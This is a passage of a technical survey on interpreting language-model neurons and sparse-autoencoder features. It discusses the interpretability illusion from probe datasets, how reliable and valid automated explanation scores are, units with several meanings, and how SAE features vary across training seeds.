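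The images also differ. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal images but only 0.5% of ADE20k images. Pascal's bedroom images tend to show a person or an animal on a bed with little of the room visible, whereas ADE20k's show whole rooms. Neuron 239 might respond to something horses and pool tables have in common, perhaps four legs under a large body, and get whichever label was available in each dataset. This is only a guess, but if it is right, both labels are wrong in the same way as "crosswalk" was for a neuron that responds to horizontal lines.

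The neurons could also be polysemantic, with a different meaning showing up on each dataset. Ramaswamy and colleagues rejected this explanation after finding that only seven of the 69 mismatched neurons were strongly active for both concepts. But their check could miss polysemantic neurons, because overlap depends on how common a concept is as well as on what the neuron does. A neuron that responds to dogs could easily fall below an overlap of 0.04 on a dataset with hardly any dogs. Some of the other 62 neurons may therefore have two meanings, even if neither dataset can show both.

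The choice of images also matters when researchers look for a concept's direction instead of labelling existing neurons. They train a linear classifier on the network's activations to tell images with the concept from images without it, and take the classifier's weights as the direction. Ramaswamy and colleagues did this for 32 concepts on each collection. The classifiers worked well, with an average AUROC of about 0.9, but the two directions for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of less than 0.1, where 1 would mean identical and 0 perpendicular. These could be dataset-level concepts in Bolukbasi and colleagues' sense, but the low similarity doesn't prove it, because a network may have several different directions that all identify a ceiling or a rock. Testing each classifier on the other collection would show whether its direction carries over.

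The study tests these methods on only one scene classifier, since few image collections have the necessary labels. Still, it shows that the illusion doesn't depend on BERT's sentence summaries or on people imagining patterns, because Network Dissection assigns its labels by a fixed formula.

### Using a broader collection

The obvious remedy is to use a probe dataset with many kinds of text, because a pattern that appears in code, books and academic papers is less likely to be peculiar to one of them. In *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024) give the variety of their dataset as one reason their work may avoid the illusion. They drew 10,000 prompts from the Pile and collected the 20 that activated each neuron most. They checked 50 of these sets and found that every set included text from at least two of the Pile's component datasets, and 37 included text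 from three to five.

Combining corpora only helps if sentences from each can reach a neuron's list of top examples. Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the activations of the top ten sentences for every neuron and every pair of corpora, and the two ranges overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the other 62%, all ten sentences from one corpus had higher activations than any sentence from the other. If an index merged two such corpora and kept ten examples, all ten would come from one corpus. The entry would look more reliable because the dataset was larger, but it would list the same sentences as an index of that corpus alone. Neo and colleagues acknowledge that this could happen with the Pile, for example if a neuron reached its highest activations only in ordinary prose.

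Keeping a separate list for each source, as GLUScope keeps one for each sign combination, solves this problem. The explainer can then look for a description that fits all the lists, or report that it can't find one. The lists still leave out any kind of text that none of the sources contains, and the number of possible sources has no natural limit.

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend choosing a probe dataset that resembles the training data, and suggest a way to measure the resemblance. They removed the scene classifier's final layer and trained a new one, using only probe images, to reproduce the network's original predictions. The new layer agreed with the original on 75.7% of predictions with ADE20k and 63.7% with Pascal. Agreement was 89.3% for a bird classifier whose probe and training images came from the same dataset. Low agreement suggests that the probe images don't capture the distinctions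 the network makes, but the test doesn't assess individual neurons.

This advice is harder to follow for language models whose developers don't release the training data. It also depends on people using the index to understand the model on inputs like those it was trained on. Someone investigating an unusual failure may care most about inputs that were rare or absent in training, and a representative sample of the training data would contain few of them.

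### Neurons tied to one next word

Neo and colleagues' other reason is that they studied *next-token neurons*, whose output weights closely match the vector that the model uses for a particular token. When such a neuron is strongly active, it pushes the model towards predicting that token. The researchers expect these neurons to behave more consistently than the ones in BERT because the output weights don't change with the text.

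They argue for this consistency more than they test it, and their own examples show that it reveals little about the inputs. In GPT-2 Large, one neuron promotes the word "number". It activates in phrases like "peaked at number one" and in phrases like "mobile number" or "passport number", with different attention heads responsible in each case. An index built on music journalism would describe this neuron as responding to chart positions, and one built on application forms would describe it as responding to contact details. Both descriptions would be incomplete in the way Bolukbasi and colleagues warn about.

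Including the promoted token in the entry would help a reader here, because it connects the two kinds of text. But few neurons may be this easy to summarise. Neo and colleagues selected 200 of the 25,600 neurons in the last five layers of GPT-2 Large, taking the 40 best matches from each layer.

### Looking beyond the top examples

Oikarinen and colleagues accept that the choice of dataset matters, but they think the illusion arose because Bolukbasi and colleagues looked only at the inputs with the highest activations, which measures only recall.

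This objection is correct in the two-dimensional example. Suppose someone describes the neuron as responding to song questions and predicts an activation of 1 for songs and 0 for everything else. The top examples all fit the description, but the correlation between prediction and activation across all the questions is only 0.11, because half of the song questions have the lowest activation in the corpus. Scoring the description on ordinary text would have revealed the mistake without a second dataset.

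Looking at the whole range of activations can correct a description that is wrong about the probe dataset, but not one that is right about the probe dataset and wrong about other data. If the cluster with the lowest activation in the example contained questions about jobs instead of songs, the same description would have a correlation of 0.92 across the whole question corpus. Nothing in that corpus would show that dated events activate the neuron just as strongly. On the two corpora together, the correlation would fall to 0.58.

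### Writing new inputs

Another approach is to create inputs that the dataset lacks. Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *N2G*, cite the BERT study as a reason for doing this. Their tool summarises a neuron as a graph of the tokens that activate it and the earlier tokens it requires. It starts with top activating texts and proceeds as follows:

1. Shorten each text to the words the neuron needs, keeping at least half of the original activation.
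2. Hide each remaining word in turn and measure how much the activation falls.
3. Where a word matters, have BERT suggest likely replacements and make a new text with each one.
4. Run the new texts through the subject model and add the results to the graph.

The replacements show whether a neuron responds only to one exact word or also to similar ones, which the original texts may not reveal. But every new text is a slight variation on an old one. From a question about the meaning of a song, the tool could plausibly produce a question about the meaning of a film. It would be very unlikely to produce a text about a wartime pilot or a character with a briefcase, so it would miss the other patterns that a neuron like 221 responds to.

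Foote and colleagues tested the tool on 50 random neurons from each layer of a small six-layer language model. They built each neuron's graph from half of its 20 top activating texts and used it to predict activity in the other half. The average F1 score on active tokens fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.42 in the last, where neurons tend to respond to more abstract patterns. Since the test texts were also top activating examples from the same dataset, these scores don't show whether the added variations made the graphs more accurate on other kinds of text.

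## Whether scores can be relied on

A score of 0.8 for one description and 0.5 for another is good evidence that the first is better only if the score is both reliable and valid. A score is *reliable* if repeated measurements of the same unit give about the same value. It is *valid* if it measures what it should, which here means how well a description tells a reader what activates the unit. A score can be reliable without being valid, like a scale that always shows two kilos too much, but a score that changes at random can't be a valid measure of any single unit.

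### Scoring the same features again

Van der Ben and colleagues tested reliability on SAE features from two language models, the small Pythia-160M and the Swiss multilingual model Apertus-8B. They scored the same features repeatedly, about 250 in most experiments, and changed one part of the pipeline at a time:

- Corpus: the Pile, C4 (cleaned web text), Wikipedia, or code from GitHub.
- Draw: ten texts chosen at random from the 100 that activate the feature most, with a new description each time. They made five draws.
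- Explainer: Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini.
- Paraphrase: the original description or one of three rewordings, all tested on the same texts.

They measured stability with the *intraclass correlation*, the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features:

$$\mathrm{ICC}=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

Suppose scores vary between features with a standard deviation of 0.1, and repeated scores of one feature also have a standard deviation of 0.1. The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is then 0.01/(0.01 + 0.01), or 0.5. If the standard deviation of repeated scores rises to 0.2, the ICC drops to 0.2. The estimated ICC can fall slightly below zero when repeated scores of one feature differ more than scores of different features. Van der Ben and colleagues call values below 0.5 poor and values of 0.75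 or more good.

| What changed | Model | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | Pythia-160M | 0.028 | 0.151 | 0.076 | 0.122 |
| Corpus | Apertus-8B | 0.155 | 0.414 | 0.018 | 0.110 |
| Draw | Pythia-160M | −0.021 | 0.178 | 0.349 | −0.010 |
| Draw | Apertus-8B | −0.049 | 0.071 | 0.162 | −0.078 |
| Explainer | Pythia-160M | 0.568 | 0.747 | 0.295 | 0.480 |
| Explainer | Apertus-8B | 0.435 | 0.846 | 0.129 | 0.289 |
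| Paraphrase | Pythia-160M | 0.860 | 0.824 | 0.240 | 0.650 |
| Paraphrase | Apertus-8B | 0.930 | 0.926 | 0.267 | 0.849 |

Rewording a description hardly affects simulation and detection scores, and detection scores also stay quite stable when the explainer changes. But all sixteen values for corpus and draw, the two conditions in which the texts change, are poor. The description may have little to do with this. In three of the five draws for one Pythia feature, the printed description is identical ("Algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions"), yet the simulation scores are 0.251, 0.729 and −0.008.

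The draws weren't entirely independent. The mean simulation score on Pythia-160M was 0.206, 0.273, 0.522, 0.081 and −0.124 in the five draws, and the means on Apertus-8B rose and fell in nearly the same way (0.151, 0.205, 0.459, 0.085 and −0.128). An average over more than 200 features should barely change between draws if each feature gets its own random sample. Something must have shifted all the features together, perhaps a shared random seed that picked the same ranks from every list of 100. These shifts lower the ICC even though they don't change which features score best. Removing them would raise it only a little, to about 0.12 for simulation on Pythia-160M, judging by the published means and standard deviations.

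Van der Ben and colleagues also conclude that fuzzing is unreliable under every condition and that nobody should use it alone. This may apply mainly to their version of the test, which gave average scores between 0.51 and 0.57, where guessing gives 0.5. Paulo and colleagues reported medians around 0.75. If almost every feature scores near chance, the ICC has few real differences between features to detect.

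### Steady averages and unstable rankings

Many users care less about exact scores than about which units score best. To compare two lists of the $k$ best features, van der Ben and colleagues used the Jaccard overlap, or intersection over union. Two lists of ten that share four features contain 16 different features, so their overlap is 4/16, or 0.25. For two random lists from $N$ features, the expected overlap is roughly $k/(2N-k)$, which is 0.027 for lists of ten from 190 features. The *lift* is the observed overlap divided by the expected overlap, so a lift of 1 means the lists agree no better than chance.

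For simulation on Pythia-160M, the lift was 0.68 across corpora and 0.82 across draws. On average, the lists of the ten best features had fewer than one feature in common, but between paraphrases they shared about seven.

Mean simulation scores on Pythia-160M stayed between 0.567 and 0.705 on all four corpora because the ups and downs of individual features cancel out. If each feature's score varies at random with a standard deviation of 0.25, the mean of 190 features varies by only 0.25/√190, or about 0.018. A top-ten list magnifies random variation because it selects the features that happened to score high this time. Ties make top-ten lists of detection scores even less reliable. With ten activating and ten random passages, scores move in steps of 0.05, and all the detection scores in the paper's worked examples are 0.50, 0.55, 0.60 or 0.65, so many features presumably tie for a place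 in the top ten.

A low ICC across corpora may reflect real differences between the corpora rather than measurement noise. A feature that responds to legal language, for example, may deserve a good score on one corpus and a poor one on another. Van der Ben and colleagues accept this but note that the rankings also disagree between the Pile and C4, which they regard as similar collections of general web text. They report a lift of 0.68 for this pair on both models, but their table has that figure for all four corpora together on Pythia-160M, and 0.97 for Apertus-8B. This discrepancy weakens their evidence, and the Pile's code and scientific papers also make it less similar to C4 than they suggest. The five draws are better evidence of noise because all of their texts come from the Pile.

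The experiment also tests SAE features for the interpretability illusion, since it describes the same features separately on each corpus. One Apertus feature got these descriptions:

| Corpus | Description (shortened) | Simulation score |
|---|---|---|
| The Pile | Headings, titles or introductory sections | 0.677 |
| C4 | Physical properties, processes or characteristics of objects | 0.773 |
| Wikipedia | Attribution of statements, observations or beliefs | 0.823 |
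| GitHub code | Assembly language code, including comments | 0.822 |

Four descriptions of this feature all score well, each on the corpus it came from, yet they have no obvious connection, much like the patterns of neuron 221 in BERT. Van der Ben and colleagues present the feature as an example of stability because its scores stay close together, but for a reader of an index it is closer to a warning.

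This feature may not be unusual. Its descriptions have an average embedding similarity of 0.836, and the average for all the Apertus features tested is lower, at 0.824. Descriptions based on five draws from a single corpus had a similarity of 0.878, so changing the corpus alters descriptions more than resampling does.

Researchers also use average scores to decide which type of autoencoder is best. Van der Ben and colleagues compared three types and estimated how much of the variation in scores came from each choice. For simulation on Pythia-160M, corpus and draw together accounted for 88% and the type of autoencoder for 2%. The type had its largest effect in detection on Apertus-8B, where it accounted for 15% and the corpus for 46%. These estimates are approximate because the experiments didn't cover every combination of choices.

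### Two sanity checks

A repeatable score could still reward the wrong descriptions. Oikarinen and colleagues checked for one such fault with the *extra labels* test described earlier, in which they doubled the number of inputs that carry a concept's label. They paired it with a *missing labels* test, in which they removed the label from a random half of the inputs that had it. For a neuron active on pictures of pets, extra labels imitate a description that is too broad, such as "animal", and missing labels imitate one that is too narrow, such as "dog".

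A sound score should fall in both tests. The table shows the percentage of real neurons for which each score fell by more than 0.001, averaged over eight settings with image and language models. To pass, a score needed a percentage above 90 in both tests, for these neurons and for idealised ones that match their concept perfectly.

| Score | Typical use | Fell with missing labels | Fell with extra labels | Result |
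|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | People check the top examples | 99% | 0% | Fails |
| Balanced accuracy | Detection and fuzzing | 99% | 54% | Fails |
| AUROC | Detection and fuzzing | 95% | 59% | Fails |
| Correlation, top-and-random texts | OpenAI's simulation | 88% | 60% | Fails |
| Precision | Tests on generated inputs | 46% | 100% | Fails |
| Difference in mean activation | Tests on generated inputs | 60% | 99% | Fails |
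| Plain accuracy | Labelled data | 24% | 70% | Fails |
| Intersection over union | Network Dissection | 94% | 100% | Passes |
| F1 score | Labelled data | 94% | 100% | Passes |
| Correlation, uniform sample | Simulation on ordinary data | 99% | 100% | Passes |

Cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve also passed. Most failures come from rare concepts, as with balanced accuracy earlier. For idealised neurons active on more than 10% of inputs, every score except recall passes the extra labels test, but few SAE features are active nearly that often.

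Passing the test is a minimum requirement. A drop of 0.001 counts as a pass when the scores come from a fully labelled dataset, but in a pipeline that tests 20 passages, random variation between samples would hide it. Removing labels at random also differs from the mistakes explainers make, though for descriptions that are too broad, Oikarinen and colleagues got nearly identical results with real broader categories.

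Another test used neurons whose meaning is known, such as an image classifier's output neuron for one category. It scored every pairing of a neuron with a concept and measured how consistently the correct pairings ranked highest, where 1 is perfect and random scores give about 0. Correlation on a uniform sample did best with 0.88, while top-and-random correlation reached only 0.66. Balanced accuracy got 0.80, close to the F1 score and intersection over union, which both got 0.81. Balanced accuracy can therefore distinguish a correct concept from an unrelated one, even though it often can't distinguish it from one that is too broad. Hidden neurons rarely have a single correct concept, so nobody can run this test on most of an index.

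### Good scores for untrained networks

Another way to check validity is to run the pipeline on a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this with Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each model they trained autoencoders on several versions:

- the normal trained model;
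- the model at the start of its training, with its initial random weights;
- the trained model with its weights replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance, either including or excluding the vectors that represent the tokens;
- a control in which every occurrence of a token gets a new random vector, so that the same word never looks the same twice.

Llama 3.1 70B described and scored 100 randomly chosen features from each autoencoder. In the largest model, the fuzzing scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. Detection gave similar results. In the smallest models, the randomised versions scored noticeably lower than the trained ones.

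A network with random weights can have describable features because it still processes each word consistently. If every "dog" starts as the same vector, the random layers turn it into similar vectors each time, and an autoencoder can find a direction for it. The explainer then describes the feature as "the word 'dog'", and the scorer confirms that this description predicts the activations. The description is correct and its score is justified, but the score is not evidence that the network learned a concept in training.

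Heap and colleagues found a simple measure that does separate the versions. They took each feature's top activating examples and calculated what share $p_i$ of its total activation fell on each distinct token:

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

A feature active on a single token has an entropy $H$ of 0, and one whose activation is spread evenly over eight tokens has an entropy of 3. Entropy rose in the later layers of the trained models, where one would expect more abstract features, but tended to stay low in the randomised models. The control's features mean nothing, yet they had high entropy in every layer, so high entropy is a good sign only when the description also scores well.

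Two earlier studies found differences between trained and random networks. Bricken and colleagues (2023) found that scores distinguished trained from random one-layer transformers, and Karvonen and colleagues (2024) found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from a trained chess model than from a random one. Heap and colleagues reply that the gap narrows as language models grow, and that useful chess concepts needn't be rare in the way many words are. They tested only one family of models with one explainer. They claim that average scores don't show autoencoders finding anything beyond what a random network contains, but they don't rule out that autoencoders do.

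Their scores also rose with model size for every version except the control. They suspect that the larger autoencoders used for larger models have more specific features, which makes the scorer's task easier. A higher average in a bigger index may therefore not reflect better understanding.

### Tracing a poor entry to its cause

A low score doesn't show whether the explainer missed a pattern or the unit has none. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes an interactive system for telling these cases apart and applies it to 16,384 SAE features from one layer of Gemma 2 9B. Each feature has nine scores, one for each combination of three explainers (Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) and three scoring methods (fuzzing, detection and embedding).

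The system also measures how far the explainers agree. It splits their descriptions into phrases and groups phrases with similar meanings. A phrase counts fully if all three explainers wrote something similar, half if two did, and not at all if only one did. Three people with interpretability research experience then examined features in stages. They first looked for pairs of features that divide a concept arbitrarily, then judged whether descriptions fit the activating examples, and finally looked for the cause of any mismatch. Each inspected a small sample, and a classifier trained on their judgements labelled the rest.

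| Category | Meaning | Share of features, by expert |
|---|---|---|
| Well explained | The descriptions match the examples | 51%, 46%, 45% |
| Noisy activation | The examples have no common pattern | 43%, 45%, 46% |
| Missed syntax | The explainers overlooked a pattern in the form, such as a shared prefix | 0.4%, 7.2%, 5.0% |
| Missed context | The explainers overlooked a shared subject or tone | 4.5%, 1.5%, 3.6% |
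| Incoherent splitting | Two features divide one concept arbitrarily | 0.3%, 0.1%, 0.3% |

On these figures, most poor entries are due to the features themselves, so a better explainer wouldn't fix them. The exact shares aren't very reliable, though. Each expert personally assigned a final category to only about 100 features, and 18% to 24% of those were noisy. Kim and colleagues checked the labels against a reference set of 233 features, which one team member had labelled with help from a language model. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the experts' own labels scored 0.60 to 0.65 and the classifier's only 0.23 to 0.29. Some "noisy" features may also be polysemantic, a category the system doesn't have.

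The researchers also tried replacing the experts with fixed cut-offs on the automatic measures. This rule labelled 58% of the noisy features in the reference set as well explained. The cut-off was lenient, requiring an average score of only 0.35 on a scale where they put guessing at 0.5, and a stricter one might have let fewer through. The experts recognised 67% to 87% of the noisy features as noisy. They made little use of the scores. Only one consulted them to confirm judgements, and never changed a judgement as a result.

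Scores that are calculated for one feature at a time can't detect some faults. In one case, a feature was active on words that begin with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which had its own feature. Both features were described accurately, but someone who used the first to find words with that prefix would miss "state", one of the most common, and could only discover why by comparing the two features.

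Agreement between explainers can mislead, because models can share a mistake and readers can be swayed by the consensus. One expert read the shared phrases before the examples and later changed three labels to "well explained". Kim and colleagues attribute the changes to this order and recommend looking at the examples first.

### Filtering an index by score

If a user kept only entries that score above some cut-off, many would pass or fail by luck when scores are as unstable as those in van der Ben and colleagues' experiment. Detection scores on Pythia-160M averaged about 0.62, with an intraclass correlation of 0.178 across draws. A feature that scores 0.72 on one draw would therefore be expected to score about 0.64 on the next (0.62 + 0.178 × 0.10), and one that scores 0.52 about 0.60.

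Averaging over several draws makes a score more reliable. If the errors are independent, the reliability of an average of $m$ draws is

$$\frac{m\,r}{1+(m-1)\,r}$$

where $r$ is the ICC of a single draw. At 0.178, it takes 14 draws to reach 0.75. To find out whether an index needs this, van der Ben and colleagues suggest scoring a sample of features on several draws. They advise caution if the ICC is below 0.5 or the lift of the top lists is below 2. Their own check on Pythia-160M, with five draws, took about 6,000 calls to a language model and six hours.

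Drawing more samples won't remove errors that recur in every sample. A description that is too broad will usually pass a detection test against random passages each time, and a feature that only marks one word will keep scoring well. If more abstract features are harder to describe, a strict score cut-off could leave a user with mostly single-word features.

Sorting results by score is safer than using scores to hide entries. If a low-scoring feature's activating examples clearly share a prefix or a subject, the feature may only need a new description, but a filter would hide it before anyone noticed.

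## Units with several meanings, and the choice of what to index

Repeated scoring can show that a description is poor, but an index entry that allows only one meaning can't fully describe a unit that has several. Neuron 3815 in the last layer of GPT-2 XL is an example. OpenAI listed it among interesting neurons as "possibly monosemantic", because it seemed to have a single meaning. Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) sorted the texts that activate this neuron into groups and described each group separately in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*. One description mentions numbers and time periods, and another mentions indefinite articles ("a" and "an").

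A description that covers only the numbers misses the articles. One broad enough for both, such as "numbers and short function words", would fit a large share of English text, and the neuron is presumably inactive on most of that text.

The rule of thumb from the "stop" example, that correlation is roughly the square root of precision times recall, gives an idea of the cost. A perfect description of one of $n$ equally common meanings has a precision of 1 and a recall of $1/n$, so

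$$r\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt n}$$

If a unit responds equally often and equally strongly to n rare meanings, a description that fits exactly one of them has a correlation of about 1/√n with the unit's activation. This is 0.71 for two meanings and 0.45 for five. A broad description that covers every meaning has a correlation of only about √0.02, or 0.14, if one in 50 of the tokens that fit it activates the unit. A pipeline that keeps the highest-scoring candidate will therefore tend to choose a narrow description and drop the other meanings.

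An index can account for neurons with several meanings by storing several descriptions for each neuron. Instead of neurons, it can also list units that researchers have trained in the hope that each will have one meaning.

### Several descriptions for one neuron

PRISM, the method of Kopf and colleagues, works as follows for each unit:

1. Run web texts of 512 tokens through the subject model and average the unit's activation over each text.
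2. Take the 1% of texts with the highest averages, divide this range into 1,000 equal steps, and keep one text from each step.
3. Convert each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and sort the lists into five groups with *k-means*. This standard method places five centres, assigns every text to the nearest one, and moves the centres until the groups stop changing.
4. Show a language model the 20 texts with the highest averages in each group, with the most active tokens in brackets, and ask for a short description.

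K-means always returns as many groups as the user requests, however many meanings the unit has. To identify units with a single meaning, Kopf and colleagues calculate how similar a unit's five descriptions are. One SAE feature in a Gemma 2 model scored high because its five descriptions all refer to time, in different settings. A GPT-2 XL neuron with more varied descriptions scored 0.38, and human raters gave it 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. Kopf and colleagues report good agreement with human ratings overall, though the study had only seven participants and eight units.

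The groups depend on the topics of whole texts, which may not be what activates the unit. If a neuron responds to both numbers and grammatical articles, the two meanings can end up in the same group because a single news story can contain both.

To test a description, Kopf and colleagues had a language model write ten texts that contain the described concept. They calculated how often one of these texts activates the unit more than a random text does. For a useless description, this should happen half the time. The table shows the averages for about 60 units from each model. The single descriptions in the first row are OpenAI's, and those in the other rows come from a method that also uses the unit's effect on the output.

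| Units | Earlier single description | PRISM, average of five | PRISM, best of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, neurons | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, neurons | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| GPT-2 Small, SAE features | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 2, SAE features | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.54 |

Kopf and colleagues emphasise the last column, but the best of five scores has the same built-in advantage as the best of Transluce's 25. Their experiment with different numbers of groups is more informative. On the GPT-2 XL neurons, PRISM scored 0.75 with one group. With three groups, the best description scored 0.82 and the average was 0.69. With ten, the best scored 0.88 and the average was 0.61. Each added group gives another chance at a high score but makes the typical description worse, so an entry that lists all five will include some weak ones. The main reason for having several descriptions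 is to account for more of the neuron's activity than one does, but the test scores each description alone and so doesn't measure this.

*NeuronScope* groups descriptions instead of texts:

1. GPT-4o reads the neuron's top activating examples, from chats and web pages, and writes broad descriptions that include every plausible cue.
2. GPT-4o splits these into single conditions, each a sentence that begins "This neuron activates when" or something similar.
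3. A clustering method called HDBSCAN forms a group wherever two or more of these sentences are close together in meaning, so nobody has to choose the number of groups.
4. The sentence nearest the centre of each group becomes its description. In up to five rounds, GPT-4o writes eight new versions, a simulator scores them by correlation, and the best one goes forward.

The system produced about five descriptions per neuron for Llama-3.1-8B and between two and three for Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. The rewriting in step 4 raised the average correlation by 0.05 to 0.10, for example from 0.453 to 0.508 in layer 5 of the Llama model. Some of this gain may be luck, since the system keeps the best of up to 40 attempts. The main comparison is with the same system without step 4, so it does not show that several descriptions are better than one. The experiment also covered only the 200 most frequently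 active neurons in each layer, which may not be typical.

The worked example in *NeuronScope* is neuron 8893 in layer 5 of the Llama model. It ends with six descriptions:

- isolated symbols such as "#", or empty or oddly placed brackets, in code
- the plus sign, especially where it marks added lines in a record of code changes
- "#" at the start of a Python comment
- faulty code
- unfinished code
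- the first character of a line that begins a comment

At least two of these descriptions are nearly the same. One of GPT-4o's original descriptions was about words like "Calculate" and "Compute", but none of the final six mentions them. Programmers often write comments such as "# Calculate the average", so the calculation words and the comment signs could belong to one pattern. Checking this would require reading the excerpts.

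Another neuron in that layer got three descriptions: the word "Rolla" (a town in Missouri), towns known for an institution or event, and any populated place in the world. Each includes the one before it, so they look like one meaning described at three levels of breadth. For comparison, *NeuronScope* prints a single description written with Transluce's method. It lists Rolla, Corvallis, Fort Collins and other American towns, along with the detail that a university is often mentioned nearby. This description is probably more useful to a reader.

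PRISM's number of descriptions is a setting, and NeuronScope's depends on how GPT-4o happens to phrase its guesses, so neither is a count of the neuron's meanings. A better test of whether two descriptions are separate meanings would be to write some texts that fit only the first and others that fit only the second, then check that both sets activate the neuron.

### Training units to have one meaning

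A sparse autoencoder changes the unit instead of the entry. Let $h$ be the list of numbers at one place in the subject model for one token. The autoencoder calculates a feature activation $z_i$ for every feature in its dictionary, and uses these to reconstruct the original list:

$$z=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature, and $\hat h$ is a sum of these directions weighted by their activations, plus a constant. Researchers run a large amount of text through the subject model, collect $h$ for each token, and adjust the autoencoder's weights step by step to reduce the loss

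$$\mathcal L=\lVert h-\hat h\rVert_2^2+\lambda\sum_i |z_i|$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on activity, weighted by $\lambda$, that pushes most activations to zero. Barez and colleagues explain that the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ usually have a fixed length of 1. Otherwise the autoencoder could lower the penalty by making every activation tiny and every column long, without making fewer features active.

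The penalty also shrinks the activations. Suppose $h$ is 5 times the direction of one feature, and $\lambda$ is 2. The loss is $(5-z)^2+2z$, which is lowest at $z=4$, so the recorded activation is too low by 1. Several newer designs avoid this. A *TopK* autoencoder has no penalty and keeps only the $k$ highest activations for each token, with $k$ commonly between 32 and 150. A *JumpReLU* autoencoder learns a threshold for each feature and sets activations below it to zero.

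Training rewards only accuracy and sparsity, not meaning. This matters when researchers enlarge the dictionary, because features then tend to split into narrower ones. Barez and colleagues give the example of a feature that responds to "bank" in any sense and splits into one for investment banks and one for river banks, which are easier to describe. In less helpful cases, the new features detect only particular words.

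A larger dictionary can also leave general features inactive on some inputs that fit their descriptions. Suppose every word starting with S adds a direction $s$ to $h$, and "short" also adds its own direction $t$, where $s$ and $t$ are perpendicular and have length 1. The autoencoder can reconstruct $s+t$ with two features, each with an activation of 1, for a penalty of $2\lambda$. Or it can use one feature that points halfway between $s$ and $t$, with an activation of √2, for a penalty of $1.41\lambda$. Both reconstructions are equally good, so training favours the single feature. The feature for words starting with S then stays inactive on "short", an exception missing from its description. This is called *feature absorption*, and it would explain the earlier case of a feature that was active on words beginning with "sta" but not on "state".

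In 2024, Anthropic trained a dictionary of 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, and OpenAI trained one of 16 million on GPT-4. Outside researchers can't run their own texts through these models and read the activations, so public indexes depend on open models. For models with over 10 billion parameters, Barez and colleagues name Google's Gemma Scope and its 2025 successor, Gemma Scope 2, as the main open collections. These cover the Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 models, and Llama Scope covers Llama-3.1-8B.

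### Two training runs, two sets of features

An autoencoder starts training from random weights, which come from a number called the *seed*. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the seed and got different features. With 131,000 features for one MLP in Llama 3 8B, the runs shared only 30% of their features, so an index of one run would contain about 92,000 entries for features that another run lacks. They found the same problem in three language models, and TopK autoencoders depended more on the seed than those trained with the penalty above. The seed shouldn't matter this much if autoencoders simply find features that are already in the network. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to break down activations but not a complete list of the features the model "truly" uses.

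The percentage depends on what counts as the same feature. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026), which follows Paulo and Belrose's approach, compares each feature's direction in $W_{\text{dec}}$ and its input weights in $W_{\text{enc}}$ with those of the features in the other run. A feature is shared if both comparisons match it to the same feature in the other run and both cosine similarities exceed 0.7, which allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular, so they are very unlikely to meet this threshold by chance.

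In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. For each feature of one run, they counted how many of the other 95 runs contained a similar direction. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of them. This average is somewhat misleading, because many features recurred in nearly every run, a smaller group recurred in almost none, and few were in between. The result is higher than Paulo and Belrose's 30%, but this study used a smaller model and dictionary, and it counted a match whenever the directions in $W_{\text{dec}}$ were similar.

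Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature *stable* if it reappears in at least 95% of runs and *unstable* if it reappears in at most 5%. The two kinds differ in several ways:

| | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of tokens on which a feature is active | 0.44% | 0.18% |
| Descriptions that contain the word "substring" | 11.3% | 38.9% |
| Descriptions that contain the word "phrase" | 32.0% | 4.1% |

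Unstable features tend to respond to fragments of words and other details of form. GPT-5 classified features as stable or unstable with 88% accuracy from their descriptions alone. Unstable features also matter less to the model. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random features of each kind from the reconstruction, taking four times as many unstable ones to allow for their lower activity. Removing the stable features still did much more damage to both the reconstruction and the model's next-word predictions.

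Taken together, though, the unstable features' directions cover much the same part of the space in every run, so the features aren't just noise. Similarly, a surveyor could describe positions in the same field by distances north and east, or by distances north-east and south-east. An index entry for an unstable feature is like a description of one of those axes. It can be accurate for that autoencoder and score well, even though another run would divide the same region differently.

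The number of active features per token also has a large effect on stability. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), after training on a billion tokens, about 64% of features were stable across seeds with 64 active features per token, about 56% with 128, and almost none with 256. Stability generally rose with more training at the two lower settings but stayed near zero at 256.

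The makers of an index may not have to train many autoencoders to find the unstable features. In the same study, six statistics from a single run predicted stability with an AUROC of 0.87. An index could show each feature's predicted stability next to its score.

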